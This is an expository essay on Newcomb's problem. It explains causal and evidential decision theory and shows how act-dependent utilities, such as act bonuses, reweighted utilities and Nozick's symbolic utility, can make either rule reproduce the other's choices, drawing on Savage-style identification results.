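# Explaining choices in Newcomb's problem by utilities that depend on the act

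## Newcomb's problem and what a choice can reveal about the chooser

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a choice involving two boxes, where the contents of one depend on a prediction of the choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what their acts will lead to. Philosophers still argue about it because two ways of evaluating acts, which agree in most ordinary decisions, favor different acts here.

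People who choose differently in Newcomb's problem may follow different decision rules. Or they may follow the same rule but want different things, since someone could take one box because they like taking one box. Either explanation fits the choice, and it is not obvious that an observer could tell which is correct.

### The boxes and the numbers

One box is clear and holds $1,000 (T). The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast. The predictor's accuracy, q, is the probability that the forecast is right, whichever act the agent takes.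 The calculations here use q = 0.99.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) spells out conditions that most discussions leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them, and the agent then has ample time to think and reconsider. A less obvious condition is that an agent can use the figure q in its reasoning only if nothing it knows about itself changes the chance of a correct forecast, given the act. Neal discusses a published story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she has decided anything. The predictor may be right about 99 percent of all contestants, but this contestant has no reason to expect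 a million if she takes one box.

Decision theorists use a few standard terms to describe such situations. An *act* is what the agent does, here taking one box or two. A *state* is something the agent cannot affect, here whether the opaque box is full or empty. An *outcome* is what results from the act and the state together, such as leaving with $1,001,000. A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, written as a probability. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values something. A *decision rule* is a formula that ranks acts using the agent's credences and utilities.

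| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These four amounts can also serve as utilities if the agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Neal makes both assumptions part of the problem. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* likewise poses the question for someone who wants as much money as possible and has no other relevant desires.

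### Two decision rules

Let V(A, K) be the utility of doing act A in state K, and let P stand for the agent's credences. Causal decision theory (CDT) weights outcomes by how likely the act is to bring them about. Since neither act can change what is in the opaque box, each state keeps the same probability under both acts:

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A, K)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights outcomes by their probability conditional on the agent's taking the act:

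EDT: U(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A, K)

Each sum runs over the states. The CDT formula is David Lewis's. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that it agrees with the other founders' versions of the theory under certain assumptions about what would happen if the agent chose each act. Gallow also assumes that an outcome is a combination of an act and a state, specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. Both formulas therefore assign utility to the pair (A, K), which allows the agent to care about things other than the money.

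Suppose that the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. With money as utility, the sums are:

- CDT, one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- CDT, two boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000
- EDT, one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- EDT, two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, and an agent that follows EDT takes one. The credence of 0.5 and the accuracy of 0.99 are compatible because both hold for an agent that thinks itself equally likely to take one box or two.

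The CDT result does not depend on the figure of 0.5. If p is the credence that the opaque box is full, one-boxing scores pM and two-boxing scores pM + T, so two-boxing scores $1,000 more for every value of p. This is because the lower cell in each column of the table exceeds the upper one by $1,000. An act that does better than its rival in every state *dominates* it, and the dominance argument for two-boxing is that the agent should take the dominant act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds an imaginary friend who has looked inside the opaque box and will signal which act would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without waiting for it.

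EDT has no such independence from the numbers. One-boxing scores qM, and two-boxing scores (1 − q)M + T. One-boxing therefore comes out ahead when

qM > (1 − q)M + T, that is, (2q − 1)M > T.

With T = 1,000 and M = 1,000,000, this means q > 0.5005, so the two rules conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If M were ten times T, the threshold would rise to 0.55. Nozick presumed in 1969 that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal, who also favors taking both, thinks many people would still take only one.

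### The argument over dominance

After Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, many readers wrote in, and Nozick answered them the next year in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A common objection was that dominance reasoning is sound only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem they are not, because a full box is far more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

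Nozick had once formulated that position himself but gave it up because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing it would be evidence that he carries the gene, so he becomes a ballplayer. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because a choice of career cannot change who the man's father was. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1988) made the same complaint about noncausal decision theory in general, calling its advice in Newcomb problems an irrational policy of "managing the news".

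The argument for taking one box rests mainly on results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers fare better than two-boxers, while causal theorists answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. Nozick granted that a parallel case, such as that of the two fathers, cannot compel anyone to choose the same way in Newcomb's problem, since whatever makes the fathers' case easy and the boxes hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

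Opinion has stayed divided. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favored one box and 37 favored two; the rest proposed cheating or rejected the problem's conditions. In 2020, about 31 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward one box, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. A breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* shows that 39 percent of the whole group chose two boxes. Among the 48 decision theorists in the group, 73 percent chose two boxes and 21 percent chose one.

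### Differences in what people want

Two of the letters that Nozick discussed suggest an alternative to reading those counts as votes for EDT and CDT. The political scientist William Riker proposed that people who choose differently merely have different utility curves for money. Nozick replied that such people need not differ in their choices among ordinary gambles with money, which are the choices theorists use to measure a utility curve. If two people agree about every such gamble and still disagree about the boxes, their utility curves for money cannot explain the disagreement.

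Riker's proposal also works in only one direction. It can explain why an EDT agent would take both boxes, if $1,000 is worth nearly as much to the agent as $1,000,000. At q = 0.99, the smaller sum would have to give about 99 percent of the satisfaction of the larger. But it cannot explain why a CDT agent who prefers more money to less would take one box, because two-boxing yields more money in each state. A CDT agent would take one box only if it cared about something besides the money.

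Something else also counts in Isaac Asimov's letter, though it favors the opposite act. Asimov would take both boxes "without hesitation", expecting to lose the million, because doing so would express a willingness to gamble on free will. If the opaque box turned out to be full, the money would matter less to him than having shown that the predictor could be wrong. His reasons don't involve dominance. He values the act itself and places a further value on the act combined with one of the states, and V(A, K) can represent both values. Nozick later developed a theory of such values, which he called symbolic utility. Asimov's choice of both boxes is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that he follows CDT.

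### What an observer has to go on

Choice data are records of the options an agent faced and the one it took. A single run of Newcomb's problem gives one record. A fuller set would cover many problems, with different amounts in the boxes and predictors of different accuracy. An agent's own account of its reasons and measurements of its brain are other kinds of evidence.

The observer has to infer several things together from these records. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes this explicit with a formal model that has one variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for the agent's subjective model of the world. If the first variable is set to EDT, the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the act. If it is set to CDT, the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility supposing that an outside intervention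 imposed the act. The observer sees only the choice, which depends on the agent's decision theory, beliefs and utilities together.

Economists have met a simpler form of this difficulty. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player a share of a sum of money, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski constructs six types of proposer by combining two utility functions, one selfish and one fair-minded, with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four care only about their own money, so an even split does not reveal whether the proposer is fair or merely cautious. All six types maximize expected utility in the same way, so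 an observer only has to separate beliefs from utilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem the observer is also uncertain which decision rule the chooser follows.

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities instead of guessing at their beliefs. Doing the same simplifies Newcomb's problem a good deal. We assume from here on that the observer knows the agent's credences, including the 0.5 and the 0.99, and knows that the agent believes its act does not cause the prediction. It is reasonable to assume knowledge of causal beliefs. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove that if an agent's preferences among interventions on the world satisfy certain axioms, an observer can construct from them a causal model, a set of probabilities and a utility function on outcomes that together account for those preferences. They also characterize when the causal model is unique.

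The assumption about causal belief excludes cases in which one-boxing is no evidence against CDT. An agent who thought that its choice reached back in time and fixed the forecast would arrive at 990,000 and 11,000 under CDT as well, and would take one box. Neal describes a less exotic case, in which the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in full. The agent may then be unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and the simulation's decision does cause the forecast. With such cases excluded and the credences known, the observer still has to find out the agent's utilities and its decision rule.

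Edith and Carl share all the credences above. Edith cares only about money and follows EDT. One box scores 990,000 for her and two boxes score 11,000, so she takes one. Carl follows CDT and cares about money too, but being a person who takes one box is also worth $2,000 to him, whether the box is full or empty. One box therefore scores 0.5 × 1,002,000 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 502,000 for him, and two boxes score 501,000, so he also takes one. A textbook can exclude Carl by stipulating that only money matters, but an observer who meets him can't rely on that stipulation. The observer would record the same options, the same credences and the same choice for both agents.

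## How a utility attached to acts can reproduce any pattern of choices

Carl's utility is *act-dependent* because the same sum of money is worth more to him if he has taken one box. Edith's is *outcome-only*, since it depends only on the money. Carl's extra $2,000 makes him choose as Edith does, but he still values one-boxing at 502,000, far below her 990,000. If someone offered each of them a sure $600,000 to give up their turn, and their credences stayed the same, Carl would accept and Edith would refuse.

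A different act-dependent utility can remove this difference too. For any problem with finitely many acts and states, there is a utility that makes a CDT agent score every act exactly as an EDT agent does, and another that lets an EDT agent match the CDT agent's scores. Some of these utilities are very odd.

### Rewarding whatever the agent did

The easiest method is for an observer to wait until the agent has chosen, then assign a utility of 1 to every outcome of the chosen act and 0 to every outcome of the other acts. Under both CDT and EDT, the probabilities of the states add up to 1, so the chosen act scores 1 and the others score 0. If the record contains a full ranking of several acts, the observer can use rank numbers instead of 1 and 0. If the utility may also change from one problem to the next, the method fits any record, such as taking one box on Mondays and two on Tuesdays.

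This utility explains nothing, because the observer has copied it from the choice. Nobody could write it down in advance, and a utility constructed the same way would have fitted the opposite choice equally well. It also ignores the money, so an agent who had it would not care whether the opaque box was full. To describe Edith as a CDT agent who still cares about money, an observer has to start from her original utilities V(A, K) and change them.

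### Adding a bonus to each act

An *act bonus*, such as Carl's 2,000 for one-boxing, is a fixed amount of utility that an agent gets whenever it takes a given type of act. Since the agent gets the bonus in every state, a bonus of b(A) raises the score of act A by exactly b(A) under either rule. To turn CDT scores into EDT scores, the observer can therefore set each bonus equal to the difference between them:

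b(A) = U_EDT(A) − U_CDT(A)

For one-boxing this is 990,000 − 500,000 = 490,000. For two-boxing it is 11,000 − 501,000 = −490,000. Adding these amounts to the original utilities gives:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,490,000 | 490,000 |
| Take both boxes | 511,000 | −489,000 |

A CDT agent with these utilities and a credence of 0.5 in each state scores one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000, the same scores Edith gives them.

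Writing out the two scores shows where the bonuses come from:

b(A) = Σ [P(K | A) − P(K)] · V(A, K)

One-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.99, and a full box is worth 1,000,000 more than an empty one, so the bonus for one-boxing is 0.49 × 1,000,000. Two-boxing lowers the probability by 0.49, so its bonus is −0.49 × 1,000,000. The bonus measures how good or bad the act is as news. A CDT agent with these bonuses counts the same news value that Lewis objected to in EDT, but as something the agent likes or dislikes about the act. When an act is no evidence about the state, P(K | A) equals P(K), and the bonus is zero.

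Matching Edith's choice requires much less than matching her scores. Two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000 under CDT, so any bonus above $1,000 for one-boxing makes a CDT agent with Carl's credences take one box. One-boxing beats two-boxing by $979,000 under EDT, so an EDT agent would take both boxes only with a bonus of more than $979,000 for two-boxing. In general, the CDT agent needs a bonus of more than T, and the EDT agent needs one of more than (2q − 1)M − T.

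Only the second amount depends on the predictor's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.6 the EDT agent would need $199,000, and at 0.501 it would need $1,000, the same as the CDT agent. With an accurate predictor and a large prize, one-boxing is therefore much easier to reconcile with CDT than two-boxing is with EDT. An observer who thinks that a one-boxer follows CDT has to assume only that the agent modestly likes the act. An observer who thinks that a two-boxer follows EDT must assume that two-boxing is worth almost the whole million to the agent, or that the value of money levels off as sharply as Riker's proposal requires.

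### Reweighting each outcome

Instead of adding the same amount in both states, an observer can multiply each utility by a factor that depends on the act and the state together:

V′(A, K) = V(A, K) · P(K | A) / P(K)

When a CDT agent computes its score with V′, it multiplies by P(K), which cancels the denominator:

Σ P(K) · V′(A, K) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A, K)

The right-hand side is the EDT score with the original utilities. In the standard problem the factor is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 where the prediction is correct and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 where it is wrong. The new utilities are:

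| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,980,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 20,020 | 1,980 |

One-boxing scores 0.5 × 1,980,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 990,000 under CDT, and two-boxing scores 0.5 × 20,020 + 0.5 × 1,980 = 11,000.

This agent has stranger tastes than the one with the bonuses. It values a million dollars at nearly two million if the predictor was right, but $1,001,000 at only 20,020 if the predictor was wrong. One-boxing dominates under the act bonuses because it is better in both states. Under the reweighted utilities, neither act dominates, because one-boxing is better if the box is full and two-boxing is better if it is empty. An observer who saw only the scores could not tell which of these two CDT agents was choosing.

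The reweighted utilities also depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to take each act. If the agent became 90 percent confident that it would take one box, its credence in a full box would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. The reweighted utility of one-boxing with a full box would then be 1,000,000 × 0.99/0.892, or about 1,110,000 instead of 1,980,000. The agent would have to value the same outcome much less just because it had become more confident that it would take one box. The act bonuses would change to 98,000 for one-boxing and −882,000 for two-boxing, but the gap between them would stay at 980,000, because it equals (2q − 1)M whatever the agent expects to do.

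The reweighted utility also depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is normally a matter of convention, as it is for temperature. Adding 1,000,000 to all of Edith's utilities changes none of her choices. But if the observer reweights these larger numbers, two-boxing with an empty box comes out 1,961,980 better than one-boxing with an empty box, instead of 1,980 better. Both CDT scores rise by 1,000,000, so the agent ranks the acts as before. Edith's preferences therefore do not determine a single reweighted utility, and an observer who read V′ as a description of what someone wants would get a different description for each choice of zero.

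### The reverse map and probabilities of zero

The same method makes an EDT agent reproduce CDT scores, with the fraction turned upside down:

V″(A, K) = V(A, K) · P(K) / P(K | A)

One-boxing now has a utility of about 505,051 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. Two-boxing has a utility of 50,050,000 if the box is full and about 505 if it is empty. An EDT agent scores one-boxing at 0.99 × 505,051, or 500,000, and two-boxing at 0.01 × 50,050,000 + 0.99 × 505, or 501,000. To two-box as a CDT agent would, this EDT agent has to value the $1,001,000 it wins when the prediction is wrong at over fifty million. The additive method also works in reverse, by adding 490,000 to the utility of two-boxing and subtracting 490,000 from the utility of one-boxing.

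Both fractions can involve division by zero, but this is often harmless. If the agent gives a state zero credence and gives each act nonzero credence, then the state also has zero probability conditional on each act. It therefore contributes nothing to either score, and the observer can assign it any utility.

Suppose the predictor is perfect (q = 1) and the agent is certain that it will take both boxes. It is then certain that the opaque box is empty, although in the story the box would be full if the agent took only one. The EDT score of one-boxing is 1,000,000, all of it from the full box. (This assumes that the probability of a full box given one-boxing is 1. The usual definition of conditional probability doesn't supply that value, because the agent gives one-boxing a credence of zero.) The CDT agent gives the full box zero weight, so no finite utility for that outcome can raise the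 CDT score of one-boxing to 1,000,000. An act bonus of 1,000,000 for one-boxing can, because the agent would get it even if the box were empty.

The reverse map fails in a more ordinary case, in which the predictor is perfect and the agent is undecided. The CDT score of two-boxing includes 0.5 × 1,001,000 for the chance of winning both prizes, but an EDT agent gives that outcome no weight. Adding bonuses of 500,000 for two-boxing and −500,000 for one-boxing still reproduces the CDT scores. Act bonuses work whenever both scores are finite, whereas reweighting also requires each state that matters under one rule to have some weight under the other.

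### The same freedom in Savage's theory

Choice theorists encountered this kind of freedom while trying to infer people's beliefs from their bets. In the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act f assigns a consequence f(s), such as a sum of money, to each state s. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among such acts satisfy certain axioms, there are a probability p and a utility u such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

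Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

The theorem is usually taken to show that p is unique and that u is unique except for its zero point and unit. If so, an observer could read the agent's beliefs off its bets. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, calls the uniqueness claim correct but significantly incomplete, because it compares only representations in which utility depends on the consequence alone. Let r be any other probability that gives every state some weight. Then

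p(s) · u(x) = r(s) · [p(s)/r(s)] · u(x)

An agent with beliefs r and the *state-dependent* utility [p(s)/r(s)] · u(x) gives every act the same score as an agent with beliefs p and utility u. Robert Aumann raised this problem in letters to Savage in 1971, and Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane stated it forcefully in 1990.

If a person is indifferent between betting on an event and betting against it, at any stakes, their credence in the event may be one half, but it may also be one third if money is worth twice as much to them when the event happens. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) explains how exchange rates could cause this. If the event would change the value of one currency relative to another, the credence that an observer infers depends on the currency in which they count the payments.

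Some forms of state-dependence can be detected from choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses variations on a case from Aumann's letters, in which a Mr. Smith bets on the outcome of his wife's operation. Smith thinks she is as likely to die as to live. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x for him, but if she dies he will become more cautious, and their utility will be √x. He can bet on her death or on some event with a probability of one tenth that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet has 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a prize of $9, the expected utilities are 1.5 and 0.9, so he switches to the bet on her death. The switch violates one of Savage's axioms, and an observer who varied the prize would notice it.

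If money instead lost half its value for Smith upon her death, he would never switch. He would bet like a man who valued money equally whether she lived or died and gave the operation a two-thirds chance of success. In an extreme version, a political expert expects a candidate to win but thinks this would be so disastrous that no payoff would matter to her if it happened. She would bet like someone who had ruled out a win.

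In Newcomb's problem, we assume that the observer already knows the agent's credences, so this confusion about beliefs cannot arise. The observer still doesn't know whether the agent weights its utilities by P(K) or by P(K | A). But the algebra is the same. Replacing p with P(K | A) and r with P(K) turns the state-dependent utility into the reweighted utility V′. The only difference is that P(K | A) varies between acts, so the factor does too.

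### Letting beliefs or utilities vary with the act

Beliefs that vary with what the agent stands to win can also be compatible with Savage's axioms. Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen (2016), in *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility*, describe a man who is asked how likely it is to rain more in northern Ghana than in southern Ghana. He answers 0.5 when he would win $100 either way. Because he thinks luck is against him, his answer falls to 0.4 when the prize for the north rises to $1,000, and to 0.2 when it rises to $10,000. His choices may be exactly those of an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, even though he sounds irrational.

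To see how, take an ordinary agent with a credence of 0.5 in each of two states and a utility equal to the money. Now give the pessimist a utility equal to the square of the money, which on its own would make him fond of risk. An act that pays $300 in one state and $100 in the other has an ordinary expected value of $200. The pessimist will give it the score 200² = 40,000 if his probability P for the better state satisfies

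P · 300² + (1 − P) · 100² = 200²

This gives P = 0.375. If the higher payment rises to $900, the expected value is $500, and the same calculation gives P = 0.3. The pessimist's score is always the square of the ordinary agent's, so his pessimism exactly cancels his taste for risk, and the two agents rank all acts the same way.

Dillenberger and colleagues show that an observer can tell the two agents apart by adding lotteries with announced probabilities, assuming the pessimist doesn't distort those probabilities. The ordinary agent is indifferent between a sure $200 and an announced fifty-fifty chance of $300 or $100. The pessimist scores the lottery at 50,000 and the sure sum at 40,000, so he takes the lottery. Such lotteries would not help with Edith and Carl, because they value money in the same way and differ only over the act of taking one box, which is not among the prizes.

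Baccelli goes further and lets both the probability and the utility function change with the act. His example has three states and two acts:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| Act g | 2 | 2 | 32 |

Suppose first that utility equals the payment and that the states have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Act f scores (49 + 75 + 1)/5 = 25, and act g scores (2 + 6 + 32)/5 = 8. Now suppose instead that the agent evaluates f with the utility √x and the probabilities 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. Then f scores (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, which is the utility of a sure 25. If the agent evaluates g with the utility log₂ x and the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2, g scores (1 + 5)/2 = 3, which is the utility of a sure 8. In both descriptions the agent finds f exactly as good as a sure payment of 25 and g exactly as good as a sure 8. These sure payments are the *certainty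 equivalents* of the acts.

Comparing the acts requires converting their scores to certainty equivalents, because √x and log₂ x are different scales. The scores of 5 and 3 happen to be in the right order, but an act worth a sure 9, evaluated with utility equal to money, would score 9 and seem to beat f, which scores 5 but is worth 25. The reweighted utility in Newcomb's problem needs no such conversion, since it reproduces the EDT scores themselves.

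A more important difference is that Baccelli's agent satisfies Savage's axioms from the start, so a single probability and a single outcome-only utility already fit everything it does, and the act-dependent description is unnecessary. One-boxing has no such simple description, because two-boxing pays more whether the box is full or empty. To fit a one-boxer, the theory must let either the probabilities or the utilities vary with the act. Another important difference is that the agent has different beliefs under Baccelli's alternative description, whereas Edith and a CDT agent with reweighted utilities share all their credences and differ in which ones they use.

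### Agents who can influence the states

Probabilities naturally vary with the act when people can affect the events they bet on. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and their standard example is a homeowner who becomes careless about fire after buying insurance. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the example of a manager who secretly controls whether one of her employees is promoted and bets on the outcome. She prefers $50 to nothing, yet she is indifferent between a bet that pays $50 if the employee is promoted and $100 if not, and one that pays nothing if the employee is promoted and $100 if not. With either bet, she will refuse the promotion and collect $100.

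The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni hoped that influence of this kind would solve the problem of inferring beliefs from bets, since an agent who can shift the probabilities reveals more through its choices. Baccelli proves that it sometimes does. Suppose that the agent's probabilities vary with the act and that no state ever has probability zero. An observer wants to replace the agent's beliefs with others and compensate by rescaling utility in each state, using scale factors that may depend on the state but not on the act. The new probabilities must add up to 1 for every act, so each act places one equation on the factors. If there are as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, the equations hold only when every factor is 1, so the original beliefs are the only ones that fit.

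Even if an agent can influence the probability of every state, its beliefs may not be identifiable, meaning fixed uniquely by its choices. Baccelli considers an agent that can choose any probabilities of the form p, 1 − 2p and p for three states. It can change the probability of each state, but the first and third are always equally probable. An observer could instead attribute to it the probabilities p/2, 1 − 2p and 3p/2, while doubling its utility in the first state and cutting it to two thirds in the third. Every bet would keep the same score. This corrects Drèze, who had held that influence over every state was enough to make beliefs identifiable.

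The theorem does not cover the reweighted utility in Newcomb's problem. It requires two independent sets of probabilities for two states, and the problem meets this requirement, since the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 and 0.99 conditional on two-boxing. But the reweighted utility uses factors of 1.98 and 0.02 for one-boxing and 0.02 and 1.98 for two-boxing, and the theorem assumes that factors do not vary between acts in this way. Without that assumption, Baccelli writes, the problem is "hopeless" in any of the standard frameworks. He also doubts that utilities which depend on the act and the state in this combined way have any clear interpretation. His doubt is reasonable for V′, which changes with the agent's self-confidence and with the zero point, but it does not apply to the act bonus, which is the same in every state and has an obvious interpretation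 as liking or disliking the act.

The theorem excludes act bonuses by a separate assumption, that the agent loses the same utility whichever way it exerts its influence. Baccelli shows what may happen when the losses differ. Suppose that the manager has to spend effort worth 20 units of utility to secure the promotion, and none to prevent it. She can bet either on the promotion or on an event that she can't affect, which has a probability of one half. If a winning bet pays 100 and a losing bet pays nothing, she bets on the promotion, which gives her 100 − 20 = 80, while the other bet has an expected value of 50. Now suppose that each bet pays 50 if she wins and 40 if she loses. If she bet on the promotion, securing it would leave her with 30, so she would let it fail and take 40. She therefore prefers the other bet, which is worth 45. An observer who offered her both pairs of bets would see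 her switch, and might infer the hidden effort.

### One problem and many problems

An observer who studies a single Newcomb problem has no comparable switch to look for. In that problem, and in any other where the EDT and CDT scores are finite, each rule can reproduce the other's ranking if it is given a suitable act-dependent utility. This follows from algebra, so no single choice could count against it. It also holds whatever the agent is like, so it is no evidence that a given one-boxer is a CDT agent with a liking for one box.

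The algebra does not show that one utility function, fixed in advance, would fit the same agent in many problems. A CDT agent reproduces Edith's scores exactly only if the bonus for one-boxing exceeds the bonus for two-boxing by (2q − 1)M. This difference is $980,000 in the standard problem, $200,000 if the predictor's accuracy falls to 0.6, and $9,800 if the accuracy stays at 0.99 but the prize is only $10,000. A utility whose bonus changes like this with the payoffs or the accuracy is *problem-dependent*. Carl's bonus of $2,000 stays the same whatever the predictor's accuracy, so he would take one box even if the predictor were tossing a coin, whereas Edith would then take both.

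## What the added value might be a value of

Carl takes one box because being a person who takes one box is worth $2,000 to him. It could be worth this to him for several reasons. He may enjoy leaving the $1,000 behind. Taking one box may stand for something he admires, such as restraint, or reassure him that he has it. Or he may care more about how he reached his decision than about the act. Each of these values depends on the circumstances in a different way, and one of them would not affect his choice between the boxes.

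### Liking the act

In work on charitable giving around 1990, the economist James Andreoni used the term *warm glow* for the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. Suppose the government taxes a donor $10 and gives it to her favorite charity. If she cares only about her own spending and the charity's total income, she will give $10 less herself. If she also gets a warm glow, she will cut her gift by less, because the government's $10 doesn't feel like her own gift.

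People may get a similar feeling from cooperating. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, give a player the same four payoffs as in Newcomb's problem:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
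|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Player $0, partner $1,001,000 |
| Player defects | Player $1,001,000, partner $0 | $1,000 each |

Defecting earns the player $1,000 more in either column. If she gets a warm glow worth $2,000 from cooperating, she will cooperate under CDT, even if she is sure that her partner will defect.

A warm glow is different from caring about the partner. By cooperating, the player gives up $1,000 and makes her partner $1,000,000 better off in either column. She would therefore cooperate under CDT if she valued each dollar for her partner at more than a tenth of a cent. Her utility would still be outcome-only, since it would depend only on how much money each player ended up with. Newcomb's problem has no second player who stands to gain a million, so concern for a partner can't explain one-boxing.

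### What the act stands for

Decision theorists credit an act with the utility of the outcomes it may cause. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick argued that people also credit an act with the utility of what it symbolizes, which he called *symbolic utility*. *Rationality, Evolution, and Symbolic Utility* (Barron 2001) examines at length one of his examples, a neurotic person whose handwashing symbolizes washing away guilt. The washing doesn't remove any guilt, but being free of guilt matters so much to the person that the washing comes to matter too.

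Symbolic utility can favor either act in a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating may stand for being a cooperative person and defecting for being rational and unsentimental. The same is true in Newcomb's problem. Nozick suspected that some committed two-boxers attach great utility to being rational, as they understand it, and that this helps them accept earning less than one-boxers.

Symbolic utility is one of three parts of what Nozick called the *decision value* of an act:

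DV(A) = Wc · CEU(A) + We · EEU(A) + Ws · SU(A)

CEU is the CDT score, EEU is the EDT score and SU is the symbolic utility. Nozick believed that causal and evidential considerations are both legitimate and each deserves some weight, so the weights do not just measure how unsure the agent is about which theory is correct. He did not say how large the weights should be, and he allowed them to differ between types of problem.

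His evidence was that people change their minds when the amount in the clear box changes. As Schmidtz and Wright explain, someone with absolute confidence in dominance reasoning would take both boxes even if the clear box held only a dollar, while someone equally confident in EDT would leave the clear box even if it held close to a million. Few people are comfortable with either choice.

Decision value accounts for the change. Set symbolic utility aside, let the other two weights add up to 1, and let the clear box hold T dollars. At an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxing has the higher decision value when

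We · 980,000 > T

If the agent weights the two scores equally, it will leave the clear box until T reaches $490,000. In the standard problem, where T is $1,000, an evidential weight of just over 0.1% is enough for one-boxing.

A CDT agent with an act bonus of $490,000 for one-boxing would switch to two-boxing at the same value of T as the agent with equal weights. To tell the two agents apart, an observer would have to vary something other than T. If the predictor's accuracy fell to 0.6, the agent with equal weights would leave the clear box only if it held less than $100,000, but the agent with the bonus would still leave it if it held less than $490,000.

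### The case for a separate term

If We is zero and Wc is 1, decision value is the CDT score plus an amount for each act. A symbolic term of 2,000 for one-boxing would then make an agent choose exactly as Carl does. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to add the 2,000 to V(A, K) and keep the ordinary formula, though that would be simpler.

One of Nozick's reasons was that symbolic utility does not shrink in proportion to the chance of success. A one-tenth chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value. The philosopher David Christensen replied that a theorist can allow for this by giving every outcome of the act the same symbolic utility. If defending the Alamo had symbolic value whether or not the defenders won, the theorist can add that value to both results. Barron answers that this concedes Nozick's point, because probabilities then have no effect on the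 symbolic part. But they have no effect on any act bonus, which raises the score by the same amount whether a theorist puts it inside the outcomes or outside them. Some symbolic values do depend on the result, and V(A, K) can represent these too. Barron's example is a dissertation that will symbolize its author's self-overcoming only if the author finishes it. It would be harder to represent a case in which the act's symbolic value depends on the odds, as when someone takes a long shot in order to be daring.

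Nozick also argued that what an act symbolizes depends on the alternatives. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can stand for being cooperative because defecting would have had a higher payoff. If defecting had a lower payoff, cooperating would just be in the agent's interest. Christensen pointed out that many ordinary values work this way, since whether an act is brave or rude often depends on what else the person could have done. This is a good reply to the claim that symbolic utility is unique. But it doesn't help an observer who wants to use one utility function for an agent across many problems, because a value that changes with the alternatives is problem-dependent whether or not it is symbolic.

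Even so, symbolic utility would be a strange way to explain Edith's choices. For a CDT agent to match her scores, the symbolic advantage of one-boxing would have to equal (2q − 1)M in every problem. There is no obvious reason for that advantage to follow this formula, though one-boxing might well symbolize less when the predictor is less reliable.

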